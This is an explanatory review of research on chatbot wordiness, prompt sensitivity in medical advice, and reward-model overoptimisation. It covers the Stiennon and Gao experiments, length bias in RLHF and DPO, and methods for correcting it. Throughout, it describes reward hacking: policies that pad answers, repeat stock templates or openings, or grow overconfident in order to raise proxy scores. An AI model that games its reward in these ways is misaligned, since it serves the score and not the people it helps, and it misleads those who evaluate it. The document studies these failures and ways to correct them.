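MIT News describes the result as a 7 to 9 per cent increase in suggestions to manage at home, but the 7 points include changes in both directions. Switches to managing at home rose by 4.6 points, and switches the other way offset part of that. With typing errors, most of the extra changes were towards more care. This fits the paper's finding that overall accuracy did not change. The direction still matters because wrongly keeping a sick patient at home is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary appointment.

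Colourful language had the largest effect, but it may also have changed how serious the symptoms sounded. Extra spaces could not have changed that, so their smaller effect is better evidence of prompt sensitivity. MIT News also reports that, in follow-up work, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how clinicians and models respond to changes in gender, style and format.

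*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that slight rephrasing can change a diagnosis, but the average effects it reports are mild. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Replacing medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", lowered the share of valid responses from 98 or 99 per cent to about 96. Rephrasing or reordering sentences lowered it to between 93 and 95. In one example, rephrasing the question changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs.

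The study measured how similar the replies were to reference answers, not how complete they were. It compared numerical representations of the texts, and the similarity scores fell by two to eight points. Alkaeed notes that such scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease, so they could also miss an omitted warning. Some replacements were not synonyms. In one of the paper's examples, "stethoscope" replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body.

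Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) found a larger effect from much larger changes in style in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They had a Gemini model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices. One was clinical, one reflected worries about money and work, and one drew on family, tradition and metaphor. A separate model checked that every original fact was still there. Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, averaged 63.5 per cent accuracy with the clinical voice and 54.6 and 53.1 per cent with the other two.

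In the clinical version of one case, a patient with dementia had "no hallucinations", and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the version with metaphors, the patient said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves the visual hallucinations the patient had denied.

The retellings in the two non-clinical voices were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some relevant detail, such as a home remedy. In 84 cases, the retelling about money and work also included the whole original text. Accuracy in those cases was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice, so missing facts cannot explain the gap, though the added details might.

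Telling the 11 models in this comparison to ignore the patient's way of speaking reduced the average loss only from 9.8 to 8.5 points. When the same models first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical description and then answered from that description, the loss fell to 4.7 points. The models therefore seem to have had some of the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it when the patient's own words were used.

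### Separating the wording from the form of the answer

No study completely separates all three causes, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues come closest for recent models. They used the physician-checked rewrites to keep the facts fixed while varying the patient's wording and the form of the answer. Their 60 cases came from an earlier study, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. That study required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department.

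Fraile Navarro's team tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the advice fell within the earlier study's accepted range.

| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, structured | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Rewriting the cases in a patient's style raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 when they answered freely. Wording alone had no consistent effect on average accuracy, although individual answers may have changed. For the rewritten cases, the form of the answer made a difference of 5.7 points. This comparison is imperfect because the original letter format also ruled out clarifying questions and required a confidence score, and because two model judges had to convert the free-text answers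 into letters.

The form of the answer mattered most in the four clear emergencies. Models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of answers to the original letter prompt and 21 per cent of letter answers to the rewritten cases, but in 50 per cent of free-text answers. All the free-text answers that underestimated the urgency recommended same-day care, which the judges counted as C, the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In 60 per cent of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report. A single-letter answer cannot include such a condition, but a completeness checklist could give credit for it.

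## OpenAI's summarisation experiment and the measurement of overoptimisation

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on overoptimisation, and the first paper it cited for this reported an experiment on summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site whose users often add a short summary to a long post, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The researchers kept about 123,000 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

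The training followed the steps OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. The models first learned to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and the reward model learned from about 65,000 comparisons by labellers. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the users' own. They preferred the model's summary 61 per cent of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback, and 43 per cent of the time for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate.

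### How much of the gain came from length

The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users, usually near the upper end of the permitted range. The labellers' instructions help explain why. They listed six qualities of a good summary, with more weight to be given to those near the top. Capturing the essence of the post came first and conciseness fifth. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and when labellers rated several qualities separately, the feedback-trained models improved most in coverage.

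To estimate the effect of length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices:

log-odds that A beats B = quality of A's model − quality of B's model + c × log(length of A / length of B)

The number c measures how strongly labellers favour the longer summary. If c were 1 and two summaries were equally good, labellers would choose one that was 20 per cent longer about 55 per cent of the time. Setting the two lengths equal removes the last term and gives an estimate of what labellers would choose if length made no difference.

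With this correction, raters' preference for summaries by the feedback-trained models over those by Reddit users fell by about 5 percentage points. Raters still preferred the summaries from the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 per cent of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over an imitation model of the same size.

That third is not all padding, because a longer summary can win by mentioning a fact that the shorter one omits, and the regression may still attribute the win to length. But the 48-token limit left the models little room to write more, so the experiment can't show how much they would have gained from length in a chatbot, where answers can run to hundreds of words.

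The reward model favoured length more than people did. Labellers edited summaries to improve them, then other labellers and the reward model compared the old and new versions. When an edit made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 89 per cent of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When an edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 or 66 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). The reward model therefore undervalued good cuts, so a policy trained on its scores was rewarded too little for making them.

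In another test, the researchers added a stock phrase, "What should I do?", to summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the question 66 per cent of the time, while the larger model preferred it only about 25 per cent of the time. The smaller model had presumably learned to reward the question wherever it appeared, because so many posts in the training data ask for advice.

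### Pushing the summariser too far

The researchers also trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers judge the results. Policies that stayed fairly close to the starting model wrote better summaries. As the policies moved further away, the reward model's predictions of how much people would like the summaries kept rising, but labellers liked them less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

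The policy that produced the published examples had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the study's two final models. A divergence of 250 means that reinforcement learning had made the policy's typical summary more than 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote that the landlord "stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", complained in misspelt jargon about the effect on the lease, swore and ended with "pls halp". For posts about old scars, a colleague who watches Netflix at work and a wish to take up gymnastics, it wrote much the same complaint with different nouns.

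The summaries still give a rough idea of each post, which probably helped their scores. The reward model was trained on comparisons of much more ordinary summaries, so it had few or no examples of labellers rejecting this kind of text. The template is far cruder than ChatGPT's reminders that it is a language model, but it shows how optimisation can make the same wording appear in unrelated answers.

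### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. So in the second paper OpenAI cited, Gao and colleagues replaced people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

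They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n selection, which doesn't change the model at all: the model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its probability density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) for the best of n, which equals log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4, and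 choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and set that policy's average gold score to zero. These formulas fitted the gold score R best:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a controls the early rise in the gold score and b controls how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Their values depend on the method and on the proxy. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-n selection after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, which would prove little because they found the formulas by trying several.

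### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n selection, R = ad − bd², so the slope is a − 2bd and the peak is at d = a/2b. Putting this value back into the formula gives a peak height of a²/4b. (One caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b log d equals b, so the peak's height is b × exp(a/b − 1).

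The table adds the distance at which the whole gain has disappeared, and an example with invented values for a and b.

| | Best-of-n selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | a/2b | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Height of the peak | a²/4b | b × exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain gone at | a/b | exp(a/b) |
| Peak position if a = 1 and b = 0.25 | d = 2 | d = 20.1 |
| Peak height if a = 1 and b = 0.25 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
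| Gain gone if a = 1 and b = 0.25 | d = 4 | d = 54.6 |

In the example, the gain from best-of-n selection peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. The gain would fall to zero at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million answers. Even with 60,000 answers, two thirds of the peak gain would remain. Best-of-n selection is therefore a fairly safe way to optimise, if only because losing the gain takes so many answers.

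The two columns don't show that reinforcement learning is better, because in practice a and b differ between the methods, and reinforcement learning needs a far larger KL distance to reach the same proxy score. The formula for reinforcement learning also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### What moved the curves

Larger proxies delayed the decline and raised the peak. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and more than doubles its height, from 5.0 to 10.9.

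More comparisons also helped, though the effect on a and b was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons did.

The researchers trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and the larger one did not overoptimise more. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

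The result for the KL penalty is more surprising, because the penalty is meant to prevent this problem. At any distance from the starting policy, a run with the penalty had a higher proxy score than a run without it, but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much like stopping training early. It can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak in gold score, but it did not raise that peak in this experiment. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

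They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model along the way. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh feedback, the gold score becomes

R = d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

provided that a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up. Because the benefit depends on log k, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The researchers did not test this prediction. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, warn that a policy and its evaluator often end up sharing blind spots when they develop together, which new rounds of feedback would not remove.

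### Why the true score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

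If the noise has half the variance of the true score, the true score rises by two thirds of a point for every point gained on the proxy, so it keeps improving, but more slowly than the proxy score.

Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy could learn to score longer answers higher, without limit. Optimisation would then lengthen answers past the point where extra words help, while the proxy's scores kept rising. The researchers report in a footnote that, in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. This fits OpenAI's explanation of ChatGPT's wordiness well, but the footnote gives no measurements.

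Informative answers are often long, so a proxy may also use length as a sign of information. A policy can then raise its score by writing more without adding information.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold score is also a model's output, so it can be wrong too. One prompt in the paper was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the smallest number that produced the right solution, the proxy selected a sponge, which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it selected a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold model correctly scored the tornado below the sponge. But with 30,000 answers, the proxy selected a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

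Averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of such cases, but it can't remove errors that the gold model makes consistently. If the gold model gives long answers higher scores, as the raters do, an answer's gold score can rise while the answer becomes too long for a reader. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they would want on reflection. The summarisation study is useful here because human labellers judged its summaries and also saw quality rise and then fall.

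Both formulas predict a score, but not whether a policy will drift towards long answers, a pleading template or, as later happened at OpenAI, mentions of goblins.

### Later tests of the curves

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. During training on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent.

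A decline is not inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same number of points to every answer. Its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

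The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao's team had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple selection problem. If the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n random answers lies about σ√(2 log n) above the average. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers, so it can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. A limit of K on the KL divergence restricts the choice in a similar way, to roughly the best of e^K answers. If every answer could suit the prompt, the two limits together give

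gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

While K is the smaller of the two, the limit equals σ√2 × d, so it rises linearly with d, matching the early rise in Gao's formula for best-of-n selection. The result also suggests that K should grow in line with log M. Stopping optimisation sooner wastes information in the comparisons, and going much further risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons to 600,000 would raise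 √(log M) by less than 3 per cent. The researchers chose among existing answers or reweighted them, and left human preferences and the training of a policy to future work.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with model judges that chose between pairs of short stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. One 4-billion-parameter policy, trained with a judge that reasoned in writing before its verdict, reached a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by the end of the run. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, and rise with each win. Policies usually did better with judges that gave only a verdict, even though those judges had been less accurate on a fixed test. Larger judges generally produced better policies, in line with Gao's results.

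In one of the more successful runs, 94 per cent of the policy's stories began with the same line when the gold rating was at its peak. The gold judge compared only stories written for the same prompt, so it could not detect that stories for other prompts began identically. A person who rates one chatbot answer at a time has the same difficulty with a stock phrase, which may look good the first time it appears. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained an apology.

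*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model. The researchers used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate, but quality still declined with further optimisation, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Smaller models, and models that had to stay close to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

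## Training a model to write longer answers and nothing else

OpenAI's summarisation experiment could not show how much a chatbot gains from writing at length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this with answers of up to 256 tokens. They started from versions of Meta's LLaMA-7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and used three collections of preferences:

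- WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between two answers to an open-ended question.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical question sites of StackExchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the better one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of replies in conversations. A model wrote both replies, one of them under instructions to be unhelpful, so no person judged them.

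For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model and then a policy with PPO, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

### Reward gained at the same length

RLHF raised the reward scores. To find out how much of the rise came from longer answers, Singhal's team sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each group. They then averaged these differences, weighting each group by its number of answers, to get the gain in reward at equal length.

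Suppose training raises the average reward for short answers from 0 to 0.1 and for long answers from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the overall average rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that increase comes from higher rewards for answers of the same length, and the other 0.6 comes from writing long answers more often.

On WebGPT, RLHF raised the reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of this, or 2 per cent, remained when answers of similar length were compared. The share was 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit. The 2 per cent is uncertain, because few WebGPT answers from before and after RLHF were similar in length. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share was 15 per cent.

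### A reward for length alone

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / T − 1|

T is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, and one half as long gets 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is true.

The team compared the trained models with their starting points on 500 questions per collection, using a panel of simulated raters built from OpenAI models. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

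| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after standard RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average length after training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate after standard RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

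On WebGPT, training with the length reward gained six points, compared with eight for standard RLHF. On the other two datasets, it gained as much as standard RLHF.

The last row of the table helps check whether the simulated raters simply favour long answers. For this row, the researchers had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained model but won much less often, so training on length must have changed something else about the answers. On Stack, picking the longest answer did nearly as well as training, so the raters' preference for length could explain most of the gain there.

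Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repeating a sentence would lengthen an answer, but it would also move the policy far from its starting point. Adding relevant detail would reach the target length with a smaller penalty. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT and RLCD answers grew to more than 160 tokens, but the win rates fell to 53 and 51 per cent.

The experiment suggests that a higher win rate does not prove that a reward model has learned to recognise good content. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, goes too far in summarising it as showing that RLHF makes answers more helpful mostly by making them longer, since the length reward evidently improved the answers in other ways too.

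In two examples from standard RLHF, one answer improved and the other became longer but worse. Asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate, the model chose paper and plastic cups before RLHF. Afterwards it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why the other options were wrong. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, it first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After RLHF it wrote a long paragraph that began with muscle control and ended by calling the matter mostly one of "choice and comfort".

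### From a mild preference to a strong habit

The longer answer was preferred in 55.7 per cent of WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of RLCD pairs. WebGPT, the only collection with human raters, had the weakest preference for length, but its reward model depended on length the most. Among eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.67 for RLCD and 0.55 for Stack.

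The likely reason is that this reward model learned little besides a preference for longer answers. It predicted the raters' choices correctly only 61.5 per cent of the time, and it gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the raters had. Wang and colleagues describe the use of such surface features as the most common form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the developer wants.

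Even a reward model that copied the raters exactly could produce very long answers. Suppose that 200 extra tokens add 0.4 to the log-odds that a rater prefers an answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty,

π*(long) / π*(short) = π₀(long) / π₀(short) × exp((r(long) − r(short)) / β)

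With β at 0.05, close to the 0.04 that Singhal's team used, the last factor is exp(0.4 / 0.05) = exp(8), or about 3,000. If the starting policy gave the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives the long one about 3,000 times as often as the short one. Even if the starting policy gave the long answer only 1 time in 100, the trained policy gives it 97 per cent of the time.

The same preference also shifts a whole range of lengths. Each extra token adds 0.002 to the log-odds that an answer is preferred, so training multiplies the answer's relative probability by exp(0.04) per token, an increase of about 4 per cent. If the starting lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the average rises by 50² × 0.04, or 100 tokens.

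The calculation assumes that the answers are equally good, that the reward model copies the raters' bias exactly and that training reaches the optimum. If padding makes an answer worse by 0.4 in log-odds, the advantage disappears. Real training also stops before that optimum, usually after 150 to 200 steps in this study. But the reward model may exaggerate the raters' bias, as the WebGPT model apparently did, which would increase the advantage.

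In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) observed the amplification in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5 per cent. In the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's experiment, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO training on these data, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

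Park and colleagues found that the reward implied by DPO's formula had little or no correlation with answer length on the training data, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variance on answers that the trained policy wrote. Gao's team expected this kind of failure outside the training data to cause overoptimisation.

### Why raters choose longer answers

Some of the preference for length is reasonable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that longer answers generally contain more information, which raises their win rates, though more information doesn't always make an answer better. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4, used as a judge, almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, but that this alone cannot prove a bias because the longer answers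 may have been more helpful.

Appearance probably matters too, as OpenAI suggested when it launched ChatGPT. According to *ODIN* (2024), a paper by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, human and model judges can prefer a wordy, well-formatted answer even when it is less helpful. The paper attributes bias in human preferences to difficult tasks, flawed rating criteria and the limited quality of raters. A rater who cannot check every claim can still see that one answer covers more. This explanation is plausible, but *ODIN* did not test it.

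Clearer rating criteria could help. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences, tell raters to judge wordiness by what the prompt calls for, so answers of equal length to different prompts can receive different ratings. For a yes-or-no question, a plain "yes" counts as succinct, while an answer that also restates the question and gives reasons counts as verbose.

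Raters also often choose shorter answers. The shorter answer won about 44 per cent of the time in the WebGPT comparisons and about a third of the time in the conversations that *ODIN* used. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, people slightly preferred longer answers, a little more than model judges did. The preference grew with the difference in length but weakened beyond 100 words, possibly because some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

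Whether RLHF lengthens answers also depends on the quality that raters judge. A brief refusal is often the most harmless reply. When Singhal's team trained a reward model on judgements of which answer was less harmful, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and RLHF did not lengthen the answers.

### Interventions that failed

Singhal and colleagues tried seven ways of limiting length, and none worked on all three datasets. Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the reward from rising during training on WebGPT and Stack, as did discarding answers above a certain length on Stack and RLCD. Tripling the KL penalty kept WebGPT answers short, but they won only 45 per cent of comparisons with standard RLHF. Rescaling the rewards reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128 with hardly any loss in win rate, but on RLCD the win rate against standard RLHF was only 41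 per cent.

They also balanced the training data so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length remained at 0.62. Balancing worked well only on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before RLHF, and beat those of standard RLHF 57 per cent of the time. Technical answers may have more features besides length that a reward model can learn from.

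### Corrections with a formula

Park and colleagues put the correction into the DPO loss, the quantity that training minimises. If A is the preferred answer, B is the rejected one and |A| is the number of tokens in A, the loss for a pair is

−log sigmoid(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)) + α(|A| − |B|))

Ordinary DPO lacks the last term. When α is 0.01, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 inside the brackets, as if its length alone gave it a 73 per cent chance of winning. The policy then learns less from that preference. It learns more when the shorter answer wins, because length cannot explain the win.

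The corrected models wrote only slightly longer answers than before DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, their overall win rates did not change significantly. But they did better than ordinary DPO models that a strong KL penalty had kept equally short, by almost 20 points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes another change to DPO and reports 10 to 40 per cent shorter outputs.

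*ODIN* corrects the reward model instead. It has two output layers, or heads, which give each answer a quality score Q and a length score S. Both heads learn from the same preferences:

ranking loss = −log sigmoid(Q(A) + S(A) − Q(B) − S(B))

A second loss separates them:

length loss = |correlation of Q with length| − correlation of S with length

Minimising it pushes the first correlation towards 0 and the second towards 1. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads perpendicular. During reinforcement learning, the developer discards S and uses only Q.

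The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. A small panel of students also preferred answers from policies trained with *ODIN* to equally long answers from policies trained with a length penalty.

The new reward model still favoured longer answers, however. It agreed with raters 82.4 per cent of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers, but only 45.4 per cent of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73 per cent of pairs, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 66 per cent for the raters. A model can favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt even when the correlation between score and length across answers to many prompts is near zero.

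Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it:

corrected score = score − typical score of answers of that length

A smooth curve fitted to many scored answers gives the estimated typical score for each length. Suppose this is 1.0 for 200-word answers and 1.6 for 400-word answers. If a 200-word answer scores 1.5 and a 400-word answer scores 1.9, subtracting the typical scores gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.3, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

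They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the higher score to the better of two answers. A version that first subtracted 0.001 from the score for each character and then removed the remaining length trend improved the average RewardBench result by 3.11 points. The method assumes that real quality does not depend on length on average. If longer answers are often more informative, it also subtracts credit that they deserve.

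Varying an answer's content and wordiness independently is a more direct way to separate them. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate extra training pairs designed to do this.

### Reward models that now penalise length

Developers have since trained reward models on data chosen to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent and one older. A Llama model supplied three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a correct one expanded to about 480 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct one is short or expanded.

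All five models showed a length bias. The older model did no better than chance at scoring the shorter correct solutions above the wrong answer, but usually scored the expanded ones above it. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and more often scored the wrong answer above the correct one when the correct one was long. A correct solution should score higher than a wrong one even if it runs to 480 words, which a reader may well find too many for a school problem.

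The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the rewards from one of the newer models still correlated positively with answer length (0.27).

Fein's team tried to remove the bias from the models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for the long correct solutions and for the short ones, and took the difference as the direction p that represents wordiness, scaled to length 1. They then removed this component from each hidden state h:

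corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the gap between long and short solutions, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the reward models selected the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

The study also found that all five models gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure".

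### When one correction strengthens another bias

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, several of the same researchers (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argue that correcting one bias can make another worse, the effect named in the title. As an invented example, suppose a model can give either a long answer with caveats or a short, overconfident one. The reward model adds 0.4 for length and 0.4 for confidence, so the two answers tie. If a developer then removes the reward for length, the overconfident answer leads by 0.4. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy's odds of giving that answer rather than the long one are about 3,000 times the starting policy's.

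To test the idea, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using one of the newer reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each version four times. The table compares no penalty with the 8-point penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
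| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels after RLHF without the penalty, so the penalty must have caused their decline.

The researchers say that optimisation shifted from length to confidence, but the length penalty could also have raised confidence directly, because caveats take up tokens. This could happen even if the reward model did not favour confidence. The rise in confidence is also small compared with the 15-point loss in accuracy, which may have other causes, such as less room to work towards an answer. To separate the two explanations for the rise in confidence, an experiment would have to apply the same penalty with a reward model that does not favour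 confidence.

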